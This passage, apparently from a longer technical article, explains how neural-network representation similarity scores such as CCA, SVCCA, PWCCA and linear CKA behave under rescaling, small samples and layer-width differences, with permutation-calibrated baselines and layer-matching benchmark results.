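Gradient descent therefore learns to use strong directions first. Suppose the next layer is linear and learns to predict some target from $X$ by minimising half the mean squared error. Along a principal component with variance $\lambda$, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the error in the weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$. $X$ has variance 25 along $e_1$ and 0.25 along $e_2$, so with $\eta = 0.04$ the error along $e_1$ disappears in one step, while the error along $e_2$ shrinks by 1% per step and takes 69 steps to halve. In the rescaled layer, these rates are swapped.

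If training stops early, the network may never make much use of the faint direction. Kornblith and colleagues add that similar results hold for extremely wide networks. They also cite the popularity of batch normalisation as evidence that scale affects training. Batch normalisation often makes networks easier to train, even though the next layer could absorb its rescaling.

This argument fits plain gradient descent best. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so even a rotation changes how the network trains. If a score should ignore only the maps that don't affect training, CKA ignores too much for networks trained with Adam.

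*The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) shows a more basic limit of all scores computed from activations alone, including SVCCA and CKA. An output layer's updates depend on the model's errors as well as its activations, so two tasks can produce identical activations but require orthogonal updates, and these scores can't detect the difference. In one test, the tasks shared the same prompts and differed only in their label words. Choosing the best task to train on by activation similarity succeeded 20% of the time, no better than chance, while a measure that also used the errors succeeded 66.7% of the time. CKA's sensitivity to scale therefore doesn't make it a reliable guide to how a network will learn.

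### Large directions recur across networks

Kornblith and colleagues found that the scale of a direction is not an accident of each training run that a score should ignore. When they plotted CIFAR-10 images by the first two principal components of an intermediate layer, the plots for two networks with different random starts looked alike.

A more detailed comparison showed that the directions two such networks share are mostly those with the largest variance. In the 64-neuron layer before the output, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. The remaining dimensions had less variance and were less similar across the two networks, but plain CCA gives each of them as much weight as a shared dimension.

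*Weight decay*, a common penalty on the squares of a network's weights, may be one reason why scale is consistent. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the output unchanged but changes the penalty from $u^2 + v^2$ to $c^2u^2 + v^2/c^2$, where $u$ and $v$ are the lengths of the two sets of weights. The penalty is smallest when the two lengths are equal, so training with weight decay favours one of the many scales that give the same function.

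Kornblith and colleagues also found consistent scales in transformers trained to translate English into German. These networks alternate attention and feed-forward steps, and multiply every channel by a learned factor before each step. Both kinds of step begin with weighted sums that could absorb these factors, yet the factors consistently differed between the two kinds across ten random starts. CKA showed this pattern, but CCA could not because its scores are identical before and after the multiplication. CKA matched corresponding steps in different networks 78.6% of the time before the multiplication and 95.6% after it. Mean CCA matched them 85.3% of the time in both cases.

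Scale also determines the distances between inputs, which depend mainly on the largest principal components. Kornblith and colleagues point out that these distances are useful in practice. Image-generation methods, for example, measure how alike two pictures look by the distance between their representations in a trained network.

### The same example at three scales

A score with the full invariance can't distinguish a match between strong directions from a match between weak ones. Let $X$ have its original neurons, $10e_1$ and $e_2$, and compare it with two made-up layers. Layer $P$ has neurons $10e_1$ and $e_3$, so it shares only the strong neuron of $X$. Layer $Q$ has neurons $10e_3$ and $e_2$, so it shares only the weak one. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0 in both cases, so mean CCA is 0.5 for both layers. Linear CKA is 0.9999 for $P$ and 0.0001 for $Q$.

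Averaging the canonical correlations differently would not help, because the two lists of correlations are identical. By Hotelling's result, no other covariance-based score that is invariant to all invertible linear maps would help either. Kornblith and colleagues also prove that such scores become uninformative when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs.

The next table shows how each method's result changes when only the lengths of the two neurons in $X$ change. $Y$ keeps its original neurons, $10e_1$ and $0.6e_2 + 0.8e_3$.

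| Score | $X$: $10e_1$, $e_2$ | $X$: $e_1$, $e_2$ | $X$: $e_1$, $10e_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| SVCCA | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| PWCCA, weights from $X$ | 0.964 | 0.80 | 0.636 |
| PWCCA, weights from $Y$ | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| Share of variance in $X$ that $Y$ explains | 0.994 | 0.68 | 0.366 |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.71 | 0.014 |

In the last column, SVCCA keeps only $e_2$ from $X$ and only $e_1$ from $Y$. These directions are uncorrelated, so the score is 0. Linear CKA is also close to 0, because the direction with the most variance in each layer has little variance in the other.

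The layers still share information despite both low scores. Weighted sums of the neurons in $Y$ reproduce $e_1$ exactly and explain 36% of the variance of $e_2$, as before. Mean CCA has the opposite weakness, because it stays at 0.80 when the dominant pattern in $X$ changes from one that $Y$ matches perfectly to one that $Y$ matches only partly.

### Only plain CCA has the full invariance

The table also shows that only plain CCA ignores all invertible linear maps, although SVCCA and PWCCA are often described as doing so too.

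The mistake goes back to the abstract of the SVCCA paper, where Raghu and colleagues call their method "invariant to affine transform" (an affine transform is a linear map plus a constant shift). That is true of the CCA step but not of the SVD step before it. Nielsen and colleagues similarly describe the measures from the SVCCA and PWCCA papers as invariant to any linear transformation, but this doesn't affect their results because they used plain mean CCA.

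In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) say they prefer CKA partly because SVCCA and PWCCA are invariant to every invertible linear map. In the same passage, they say that neither method is invariant to orthogonal maps or to a change of overall size. These statements contradict each other, since orthogonal maps and changes of overall size are themselves invertible linear maps. SVCCA is in fact invariant to both of these, but not to every invertible linear map.

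Kornblith and colleagues give the correct properties, and the survey by Klabunde and colleagues agrees that SVCCA and PWCCA lack the full invariance:

| Score | Any invertible map | Rotation or reflection | Overall size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| SVCCA | Unchanged only if it keeps the same subspace | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| PWCCA | Can change | Can change | Unchanged |
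| Linear CKA | Can change | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The condition for SVCCA can hold over a wide range of scales and then fail suddenly. Suppose $x_1$ stays at $10e_1$ while $x_2$ grows. SVCCA at first keeps one direction of $X$ and soon keeps both, but the score stays at 1.0 because $Y$ still contributes only $e_1$. When $x_2$ reaches about 99.5 times its original length, its direction alone explains 99% of the variance in $X$, so SVCCA drops $e_1$ and the score falls to 0.

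PWCCA is partly invariant to invertible linear maps because its weights come from only one layer. Mapping the other layer doesn't change the score as long as no canonical correlations are tied, which is why the row with weights from $Y$ stays the same when an invertible map is applied to $X$. Similarly, the regression score can change under an invertible map of the predicted layer, but not of the predicting layer.

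A low mean CCA score means that no invertible linear map would bring all the paired directions into close agreement, whereas a low SVCCA score may mean only that the layers' variance lies in different directions. The objection that a score ignores scale applies fully to plain CCA but only partly to SVCCA and PWCCA.

### Same information or same organisation

This invariance is useful for testing whether two layers hold the same linearly readable information. If mean CCA between two equally wide layers is 1, any weighted sum of one layer's neurons is also a weighted sum of the other's, plus a constant. A linear classifier trained to convergence without a penalty on its weights would do equally well on either. In practice, reading a low-variance direction requires large weights, which magnify noise and which weight decay discourages. A real next layer may therefore not use the information equally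 well in both cases.

*Model stitching* tests more directly whether later layers can use another network's activations. Bansal and colleagues connected the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another through a single new layer. They trained only this layer, usually a linear map of the channels, and measured how much the error rose. The new layer can undo a linear difference between the networks, as the next layer's weights do in the absorbed-weights argument.

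On CIFAR-10, stitching together networks with different random initializations raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points at any layer, while CKA between such networks varied widely and could be as low as 0. Stitching an untrained network to a trained one raised the error much more, especially at later layers, so the stitching layer was not simply learning the task by itself. The later layers could evidently use representations that CKA scored as very different.

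These results support ignoring more than rotations when studying what later layers can compute. They don't show that mean CCA would have been high, because stitching tests only the directions that matter for the task. Bansal and colleagues add that removing useless directions, which no invertible map can do, may leave a representation just as good. They think neither orthogonal maps nor invertible linear maps are clearly the right set to ignore. With stitching, the researcher chooses the set by choosing what kind of layer to insert.

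The invariance is poorly suited to questions about how two layers organise their inputs, such as which images they place close together, which differences dominate, or which features the next layer would learn to use first. In the original layer $X$, input 1 is at a distance of 1 from input 2 and 10 from input 3. Rescaling swaps these distances, so input 3 becomes the nearest neighbour of input 1. A search for similar images would then give a different result, although mean CCA between the two versions of $X$ is exactly 1.

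## Why the scores rise when examples are few

Two unrelated layers can have a mean CCA of exactly 1. This happens when one of them has as many linearly independent neurons as the number of inputs allows, but chance agreement raises the score even with far fewer neurons.

### Layers with as many neurons as examples

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score $s$ unchanged by all invertible linear maps gives the same value to all sufficiently wide layers. For centred activations, whose rank is at most $n-1$, this means that if two layers $X$ and $X'$ each have $p$ neurons and rank $n-1$, then $s(X, Z) = s(X', Z)$ for every layer $Z$.

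The proof constructs an invertible map that turns $X$ into $X'$.

1. Centred columns lie in a space of $n-1$ dimensions. Let the columns of $E$ be an orthonormal basis for it. Then $X = EB$ and $X' = EB'$, where $B$ and $B'$ each have $n-1$ independent rows of length $p$.
2. If $p$ is larger than $n-1$, add rows to $B$ and $B'$ until both are square and invertible. Call the results $B_+$ and $B'_+$.
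3. Let $A = B_+^{-1}B'_+$. This matrix is invertible, and $B_+A = B'_+$.
4. The top $n-1$ rows of that equation are $BA = B'$, so $XA = X'$.
5. The score ignores $A$, so $s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(X', Z)$.

Nothing here depends on what the activations represent. $X$ could come from a trained network and $X'$ from a random-number generator.

When examples are few, CCA can give every comparison the same score, 1. In the running example, $X$ has the neurons $10e_1$ and $e_2$, and its canonical correlations with $Y$ are 1 and 0.6. Adding a third neuron, $0.001e_3$, to $X$ makes both correlations 1, because the three neurons span every centred pattern over four inputs and weighted sums of them reproduce both neurons of $Y$ exactly. Shuffling the rows of $Y$ or replacing it with any other layer would leave the correlations at 1.

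Real comparisons can easily reach this point. A flattened convolutional layer can have thousands of neurons, so with 1,000 images plain CCA would probably return 1 for any comparison. Kornblith and colleagues note that some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than the training set has examples. For those layers, CCA would need more images than training did. The theorem does not apply to linear CKA because $A$ is usually not a rotation.

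Some correlations equal 1 even when there are more inputs than neurons in either layer. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, point out that two subspaces must share a direction if their dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the space. For layers with $p_1$ and $p_2$ neurons compared on $n$ inputs, with centred data, at least $p_1 + p_2 - (n-1)$ canonical correlations are therefore exactly 1. Two 512-neuron layers compared on 801 inputs have at least 224 such correlations, so their mean CCA is at least 0.4375 whatever the layers contain.

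### What two unrelated layers score

With more inputs than that, no correlation has to be 1, but CCA still maximizes correlation, so some will arise by chance. The expected amount is easy to calculate for mean squared CCA, the average squared length of the columns of $Q_X$ after projection onto the subspace of $Y$.

Suppose that $X$ is Gaussian noise unrelated to $Y$. Each column of $Q_X$ then points in a random direction in the space of centred patterns. Choose $n-1$ perpendicular axes for that space so that the first $p_2$ of them span the subspace of $Y$. The squared coordinates of a column sum to 1, and no axis is special, so each averages $1/(n-1)$. Projecting onto $Y$ keeps $p_2$ of them, and therefore

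$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}\bigr] = \frac{p_2}{n-1}.$$

The *chance baseline* for mean squared CCA is $p_2/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $p_2$ is the width of the wider layer, $Y$. It does not depend on the width of the narrower layer. The formula also holds exactly for real activations of full rank, without any Gaussian assumption, when averaged over all orderings of the rows of $Y$. Averaging the projection matrix of $Y$ over these orderings gives a matrix that is unchanged when the inputs are reordered, has trace $p_2$, and sends constant vectors to zero. The only such matrix multiplies every centred vector by $p_2/(n-1)$.

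The largest correlation is much higher than the average. Bykhovskaya and Gorin describe the limit for independent Gaussian data when both widths grow in proportion to the number of samples. The list of squared correlations then settles into a fixed shape, the *Wachter distribution*. With $a = p_1/(n-1)$, $b = p_2/(n-1)$ and $a + b < 1$, its upper end puts the largest canonical correlation near

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{b(1-a)}.$$

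In one of their simulations, with 100 and 150 unrelated variables and 500 samples, this limit is 0.86, although every true correlation is zero.

For two layers of equal width, let $q = p/(n-1)$, with $q$ at most ½. The largest correlation is then near $r = 2\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, and integrating over the Wachter distribution gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar\rho] \approx \frac{r - (1-2q)\arcsin r}{\pi q}.$$

These formulas give the following scores for two unrelated layers with 512 neurons each:

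| Inputs | Inputs per neuron | Mean squared CCA | Mean CCA | Largest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,025 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 2,001 | 4 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 5,121 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 10,001 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 51,201 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The formula for mean CCA matches the scores the SVCCA tutorial gets for random numbers, both with all 500 neurons and with 20 retained directions. For small $q$, mean CCA is about $0.85\sqrt{q}$, so halving its baseline takes four times as many inputs, while halving the baseline for mean squared CCA takes twice as many.

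Small samples also inflate correlations that are real. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) gives a formula for a direction that two otherwise unrelated datasets share with true correlation $\rho$, meaning the correlation over unlimited data. For equal widths, the observed correlation is near

$$(1-q)\,\rho + \frac{q}{\rho}.$$

With 512 neurons per layer, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.92 with 2,001 inputs and as 0.82 with 10,001. The formula's value equals the upper end of the chance range when $\rho^2 = q/(1-q)$, which gives a threshold of $\rho = 0.59$ with 2,001 inputs and $\rho = 0.23$ with 10,001. A shared direction with a true correlation below the threshold does not stand out from chance.

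### What truncation and weighting repair

Because SVCCA chooses its directions before comparing the layers, its baseline follows the same formulas, with the number of retained directions in place of the number of neurons. With 2,001 inputs, keeping 50 of 512 directions lowers the mean correlation of unrelated layers from 0.44 to 0.13, while keeping 400 lowers it only to 0.39.

Unrelated layers can still score high with a 99% variance threshold, because the number of directions it keeps depends on how evenly each layer's variance is spread. In the worst case, both layers have many more neurons than there are inputs and vary about equally in every direction. The threshold then keeps about 99% of the $n-1$ dimensions available with $n$ inputs, so the two retained subspaces overlap almost completely and SVCCA is close to 1.

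*Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) describes a trade-off in choosing how many directions to keep from each dataset. If the two numbers add up to more than the number of samples, the analysis produces false correlations of 1. Staying within that limit doesn't guarantee accurate estimates. In one simulation, two datasets shared three components with true correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and each also had two stronger components of its own. All three correlations were overestimated when more than five directions were kept. Keeping fewer can lose shared components, because the stronger unshared ones are kept first.

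PWCCA's weighting doesn't lower the baseline. If every canonical correlation is 1, so is any weighted average of them, and PWCCA fails at the same point as plain CCA. With more inputs and an unrelated Gaussian layer $Y$, the canonical variables of $X$ are a random rotation of its whitened directions. Their correlations with $Y$ are unrelated to their variance, so each correlation gets the same weight on average. The expected PWCCA score therefore equals the expected mean CCA, which is 0.44 for 512 neurons and 2,001 inputs.

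### Layers of different width

The baseline makes wide layers look more alike than narrow ones. With 2,001 inputs, two unrelated layers with 128 neurons each have an expected mean squared CCA of 0.06, and two with 1,024 neurons each have 0.51. A plot of similarity against width would therefore rise even if the networks were unrelated. This is why Morcos and colleagues sampled the same number of filters from every network.

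The same problem affects comparisons between layers of one network. A layer with 64 neurons has a baseline of 0.03 against another 64-neuron layer but 0.51 against one with 1,024 neurons. A search for the layer that best matches it would be biased towards the widest candidate. Using the same inputs for every comparison doesn't help, because the baseline depends on the ratio of neurons to inputs, which still varies with layer width.

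Linear CKA's baseline also rises with width. Gröger and colleagues show that for unrelated layers whose neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the baseline grows roughly in proportion to width divided by the number of inputs while that ratio is small. They also prove that width inflates CKA between layers that really are similar. In their construction, two layers can have a true CKA of 0.25 at every width, but the measured value approaches 1 as the layers widen with the number of inputs fixed. The problem is milder when a few high-variance directions dominate both layers, because CKA weights directions by variance.

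### Measuring the baseline by shuffling

The formulas assume full rank and independent inputs, and they don't cover every variant of the scores. Gröger and colleagues instead estimate the baseline from the data by *permutation calibration*, which works for any similarity score:

1. Compute the observed score $s$.
2. Shuffle the rows of one layer, so that its activations no longer belong to the same inputs as the other layer's, and recompute the score.
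3. Repeat step 2 at least 200 times.
4. Sort the shuffled scores together with the observed one, and take as the threshold $\tau$ the value that about 5% of them exceed.
5. Report
$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\Bigl(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\Bigr).$$

Shuffling keeps each layer's width, variance and internal correlations and destroys only the correspondence between the layers. Calibration leaves a perfect score at 1 and sets any score at or below the threshold to 0. Suppose two 512-neuron layers have a mean CCA of 0.60. With 2,001 inputs, the threshold is about 0.44 and the calibrated score is 0.29. With 10,001 inputs, the threshold falls to about 0.19 and the calibrated score for the same raw score is 0.51.

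Repeating CCA with the rows of $Y$ shuffled doesn't require new whitening. The shuffle only reorders the rows of $Q_Y$, so each repetition needs just a new product $Q_X^{\mathsf T}Q_Y$ and its singular values.

Gröger and colleagues tested the method on unrelated artificial layers with 128 to 2,048 neurons and 128 to 4,096 inputs. Raw PWCCA scores approached their maximum once the number of neurons reached the number of inputs. SVCCA scores hardly changed with width because the researchers projected each layer onto a small, fixed number of directions. Calibration brought all the scores to zero.

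They also report that raw mean CCA peaks when the number of examples $n$ is about equal to the number of neurons $p$ and then falls roughly as $n/p$, although the wide-layer theorem implies that it should stay at 1. The fall probably comes from dividing by the number of neurons. A wide layer has only $n-1$ canonical correlations, all equal to 1, so dividing their sum by $p$ gives about $n/p$. A low score computed this way would not mean that the layers differ.

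Calibration can't recover information that the raw score has lost. When inputs are so few that every correlation is 1, the shuffled scores are 1 too, and the formula becomes 0/0. With more inputs, the calibrated score still doesn't estimate how much two layers share. For example, if two 512-neuron layers share exactly 256 dimensions and are otherwise unrelated, their mean squared CCA with 2,001 inputs is about 0.57. Calibration lowers this to about 0.43, although the true share is 0.50. Shuffling breaks up the shared dimensions as well, so it measures chance agreement among all 512 directions, when only 256 were unmatched.

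The rows must also be interchangeable. If each channel of a convolutional layer counts as one neuron, every image contributes many rows, and neighbouring positions in an image have similar activations. The data then behave like a smaller sample, so shuffling rows freely would make the baseline too low. For grouped data, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that preserve the groups. Here one could shuffle whole images while keeping the positions within each image in order. The same concern applies to tokens from the same document.

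### Taking the best of many layer pairs

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each form 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues prove that for unrelated models, the expected maximum exceeds the average by at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of pairs and $\sigma$ bounds how widely a chance score varies.

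Calibrating each pair of layers and then taking the maximum doesn't solve the problem, because some pairs will exceed their thresholds by luck. One solution is to apply the same shuffle of the inputs to every layer of one model, recompute the score for every pair, and record the maximum. Repeating this with new shuffles gives a baseline for the maximum. In a test with unrelated artificial layers, the highest raw CKA rose as the models went from 2 to 128 layers, while the score calibrated this way stayed flat.

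Picking the highest score from many layer pairs adds little inflation to mean squared CCA when the layers are wide. With 512 neurons per layer and 2,001 independent inputs, chance scores average 0.256 with a standard deviation of about 0.0005, so even the highest of 1,024 scores will be very close to the average. Differences in width matter far more, because the highest score will tend to come from the widest layers.

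Gröger and colleagues applied the method to the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the proposal that models become more alike as they grow, even when some process images and others text. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images, with the number of dimensions per input ranging from 0.19 to 8. Raw CKA rose with the language model's capability, but calibration reduced the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45. SVCCA, which they tested on fewer models, also lost its upward trend after calibration. For a score based on whether inputs have the same nearest neighbours in both models, the correlation barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

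All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance at the 5% level. With wide layers, chance scores vary so little that even a slight similarity is statistically significant, so a significance test can't replace the calibrated score.

### Too few neurons

Kang and colleagues found that sampling too few neurons has the opposite effect, making similarity scores too low. Neuroscientists can show an animal many images but record from only a small part of a brain region, so their activation matrices have enough rows but too few columns.

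They treat the recorded neurons as random combinations of a much larger population and compare the principal components of the sample with those of the population. With few neurons, the components mix with one another, and each sampled component spreads over many population components. Strong components survive this better than weak ones. If $\tilde M_{jb}$ is the squared overlap between component $j$ of the full population and component $b$ of a fully observed network, the expected overlap in the sample is

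$$M_{ib} = \sum_j Q_{ij}\, \tilde M_{jb},$$

where $Q_{ij}$ is the expected squared overlap between sampled component $i$ and population component $j$. Mixing spreads each overlap over more components, so less of it remains among the leading ones. Their version of SVCCA keeps only the top ten components of each layer, so it loses whatever moves outside those ten. Its chance baseline is also only $10/(n-1)$, too small to make up for the loss.

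To correct the score, Kang and colleagues estimate $Q$ and work backwards to $\tilde M$. They assume that the population's variances follow a power law, fit its exponent to the recorded data, and look for the overlaps between 0 and 1 that best reproduce the observed ones. On recordings from primate visual cortex, the correction substantially raised the similarity score between brain and model. It can recover only the first few components, because the rest are too mixed, and it depends on the power law describing the unrecorded neurons well.

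For artificial networks the remedy is simpler, because researchers can record every neuron.

### Choosing a sample and reporting the result

The number of inputs needed depends on the score. Ten inputs per neuron in the wider layer lower the baseline of mean squared CCA to 0.10, but keeping mean CCA below 0.10 for unrelated layers of equal width takes about 72 per neuron, or roughly 37,000 inputs for layers of 512 neurons. If that many aren't available, reducing both layers to the same small number of principal components lowers the baseline and makes it equal across comparisons, but it ignores whatever lies outside those components.

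A more direct check is to compute the weights $a_i$ and $b_i$ on one set of inputs, apply them to a held-out set, and measure the correlation of each pair there. For unrelated layers, these correlations average zero, and with 1,000 held-out inputs most will lie within 0.06 of zero. The check also exposes the problem with wide layers. *High-Dimension, Low Sample Size Asymptotics of Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2016) notes that when there are fewer samples than variables in the larger dataset, infinitely many pairs of weights give a perfect correlation, and that most of them will not do so on new data. When the layers are related, held-out correlations tend to be too low, because the weights fit some of the noise in the first set. The true value will usually lie between the correlations measured on the two sets.

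Every score needs a shuffled baseline beside it, computed separately for each width or sample size being compared. Mean squared CCA has a known average over shuffles, $p_2/(n-1)$, which is useful for testing the code.

A plot of all the canonical correlations can also show the chance baseline. Bykhovskaya and Gorin plot a histogram of the squared correlations together with the Wachter curve for data of the same size. When they compare ten years of weekly returns for 80 cyclical and 80 defensive stocks, most of the histogram follows the curve closely, and they interpret the few correlations beyond its upper end as signals that the two groups share. For two layers with 512 neurons each and 2,001 inputs, only correlations clearly above 0.87 would count as signals on such a plot.

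## How well the scores do where the answer is known

A shuffled baseline shows whether a score is above chance, but not whether the highest score goes to the right pair of layers. To test that, researchers need layers whose relationship they know or can reasonably assume, such as layers at the same depth in two networks that differ only in their random initialization.

### Matching layers of convolutional networks

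Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer, they found the most similar layer in every other copy and counted the match as correct if it was at the same depth. They excluded the class scores and compared the other nine layers, including the average pooling near the end, so guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest of four results from a second test, on transformers.

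| Score | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| SVCCA (mean) | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
| SVCCA (mean of squares) | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |
| Guessing | 11.1% | 8.3% |

On the convolutional networks, no CCA-based score did much better than guessing. Kornblith and colleagues tried a range of variance thresholds for SVCCA but couldn't identify the corresponding layers with any of them. Linear CKA found the right layer almost every time on the same networks, so it was possible to match the layers.

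Mean CCA was right in only about 11 of 810 comparisons, roughly an eighth as often as guessing would be, so its errors must be systematic. PWCCA was right 11.1% of the time, the same rate as guessing, but its errors may not be random either. A score that was highest for the same layer in every comparison would also be right one time in nine.

The researchers also compared this network with a residual network, and again only CKA matched the layers sensibly. Their SVCCA results resembled those of Raghu and colleagues, so the fall in similarity that Raghu's group saw towards the top layers may come more from SVCCA than from the networks.

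### Matching layers of transformers

CCA does well in an appendix to the same paper, where Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on their ten English-to-German transformers, using 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences. The part of each network that reads the English sentence has 12 steps. The researchers recorded activations at four positions within each step and ran the test separately for each.

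PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four positions. Averaged over all four, mean squared CCA was right 91.5% of the time, PWCCA 90.1% and linear CKA 83.5%. SVCCA did worse than plain CCA at every position, which suggests that the directions it discards helped identify the layers.

### Did too few inputs cause the failure?

Part of the difference between the two tests may come from sample size. Kornblith and colleagues don't say how they arranged the convolutional activations, but they probably counted each channel at each position as a separate neuron. They used the 50,000 training images because CCA-based scores are sensitive to the number of examples. The 10,000 test images would have been plenty if each channel had counted as one neuron, because no layer would then have had more than 64 neurons.

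Flattening would give these widths:

| Layers | Neurons | Images per neuron | Chance baseline, mean squared CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 16,384 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 3–5 | 8,192 | 6 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 12 | 0.08 |
| 7–8 | 2,304 | 22 | 0.05 |
| 9 (average pooling) | 64 | 781 | 0.001 |

The search is biased towards layers 1 and 2 because the baseline depends on the width of the wider layer. If layer 6 shared 30% of its directions exactly with its counterpart and the rest were unrelated, their mean squared CCA would be about 0.34. Layer 1 of the other network would reach the same score if it shared only 2% of layer 6's directions.

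The transformer test has no such bias, because all the layers are equally wide. It also has far more inputs per neuron. The paper doesn't give the width, but the two standard widths for this transformer, 512 and 1,024, would mean about 148 or 74 tokens per neuron.

A later test falls between these two. *ContraSim* (Rahamim and Belinkov, 2023) matched layers across BERT language models and across vision transformers, using about 5,000 words or images. Each layer has 768 neurons in both kinds of model, which gives about 6.5 inputs per neuron.

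| Test | Inputs per neuron | Equal widths? | PWCCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 3 to 22 in most layers | No | 11% | 99% |
| BERT | 6.5 | Yes | 38% and 55% | 72% and 77% |
| Vision transformers | 6.5 | Yes | 47% and 45% | 78% and 75% |
| Translation transformers | 74 or 148 | Yes | 87–96% | 74–96% |

BERT and the vision transformers each have two figures because they were tested on two datasets. Rahamim and Belinkov tested SVCCA only on BERT, where it scored 47% and 57%. The BERT tests used five pairs of 12-layer models, so SVCCA got five more matches out of 60 than PWCCA on one dataset and one more on the other.

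PWCCA's accuracy rises with the number of inputs per neuron, at least when the layers are equally wide, while linear CKA shows no such trend. This fits the idea that small samples and unequal widths caused much of the original failure, but that is an inference, because the tests also differ in architecture, task and data.

Sample size can't be the whole explanation. Linear regression has the same chance baseline as mean squared CCA when the wider layer predicts the narrower one, yet it was right 45.4% of the time on the same convolutional networks, compared with 10.6% for CCA. The two scores differ mainly in that regression gives strong directions more weight, so CCA's equal weighting of strong and weak directions must have caused some of its errors. SVCCA's failure at every threshold also suggests more than one cause, because keeping fewer directions lowers the chance baseline. Repeating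 the test with each channel averaged over all positions would help to separate the causes, since even the widest layers would then have about 780 images per neuron.

### Different random starts and deleted components

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested PWCCA, linear CKA and the *orthogonal Procrustes distance* against two requirements. They reasoned that a good measure should give a small distance between networks that differ only in their random initialization, and a large one when a layer has lost important information.

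The Procrustes distance rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the gap that remains. After centring both layers and scaling them so that $\lVert X \rVert_F = \lVert Y \rVert_F = 1$, its square is

$$d^2 = 2 - 2\,\lVert X^{\mathsf T} Y \rVert_*,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. For the running example, that sum is $100.6/101 = 0.996$, which lies between PWCCA's 0.964 and linear CKA's 0.9999. The Procrustes distance gives faint directions less weight than PWCCA does and more than linear CKA does.

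The test of the requirement about random starts compared all the layers of BERT models in five pairs. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was closer to every other layer of that model than to layer 7 of its partner. Linear CKA did better, placing layer 7 of the partner closer than layers 4 and 10 of the same model. The Procrustes distance distinguished layers that were at least four or five layers apart.

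Ding and colleagues suggest that a new random start mainly changes the unimportant components, while these components carry over from layer to layer within a single network. If so, PWCCA correctly measures what the layers of one network share, but much of what they share is unimportant. This failure doesn't stop PWCCA from matching layers across networks, because that test doesn't compare layers within the same network.

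To test the requirement about lost information, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the weakest, and measured the distance between what was left and the full layer. They counted a loss as detectable once this distance exceeded the distance between two models with different random starts. They also trained a linear classifier, called a *probe*, on the remaining components to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. With the full layer, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

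| Measure | Components deleted before the loss is detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

PWCCA was the most sensitive of the three, even though its threshold, the distance between networks trained from different random starts, was large. This result depends on how the correlations are averaged. The remaining components span a subspace of the original layer, so every canonical correlation between the two is 1. If the correlations are averaged over the narrower layer, as in this report, mean CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA would all stay at 1 however many components were deleted. Ding and colleagues must have counted the missing directions as correlations of 0 and taken the weights from the full layer. Using CCA to look for lost information requires doing the same.

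### Do larger distances go with different behaviour?

Ding and colleagues then tested the measures against behaviour. They chose the most accurate representation in a set as a reference. For each of the others, they measured its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy, and calculated the rank correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 would mean that more distant representations always had larger differences in accuracy.

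| What varies | Measure of behaviour | PWCCA | Procrustes | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random start | Probe, question answering | 0.763 | 0.862 | 0.876 |
| Layer and random start | Probe, film reviews | 0.829 | 0.890 | 0.905 |
| Deleted components and random start | Probe, film reviews | 0.870 | 0.860 | 0.751 |
| Fine-tuning only | Accuracy on unusual sentences | 0.568 | 0.551 | 0.462 |
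| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.204 | 0.243 | 0.227 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.031 | 0.071 | 0.122 |

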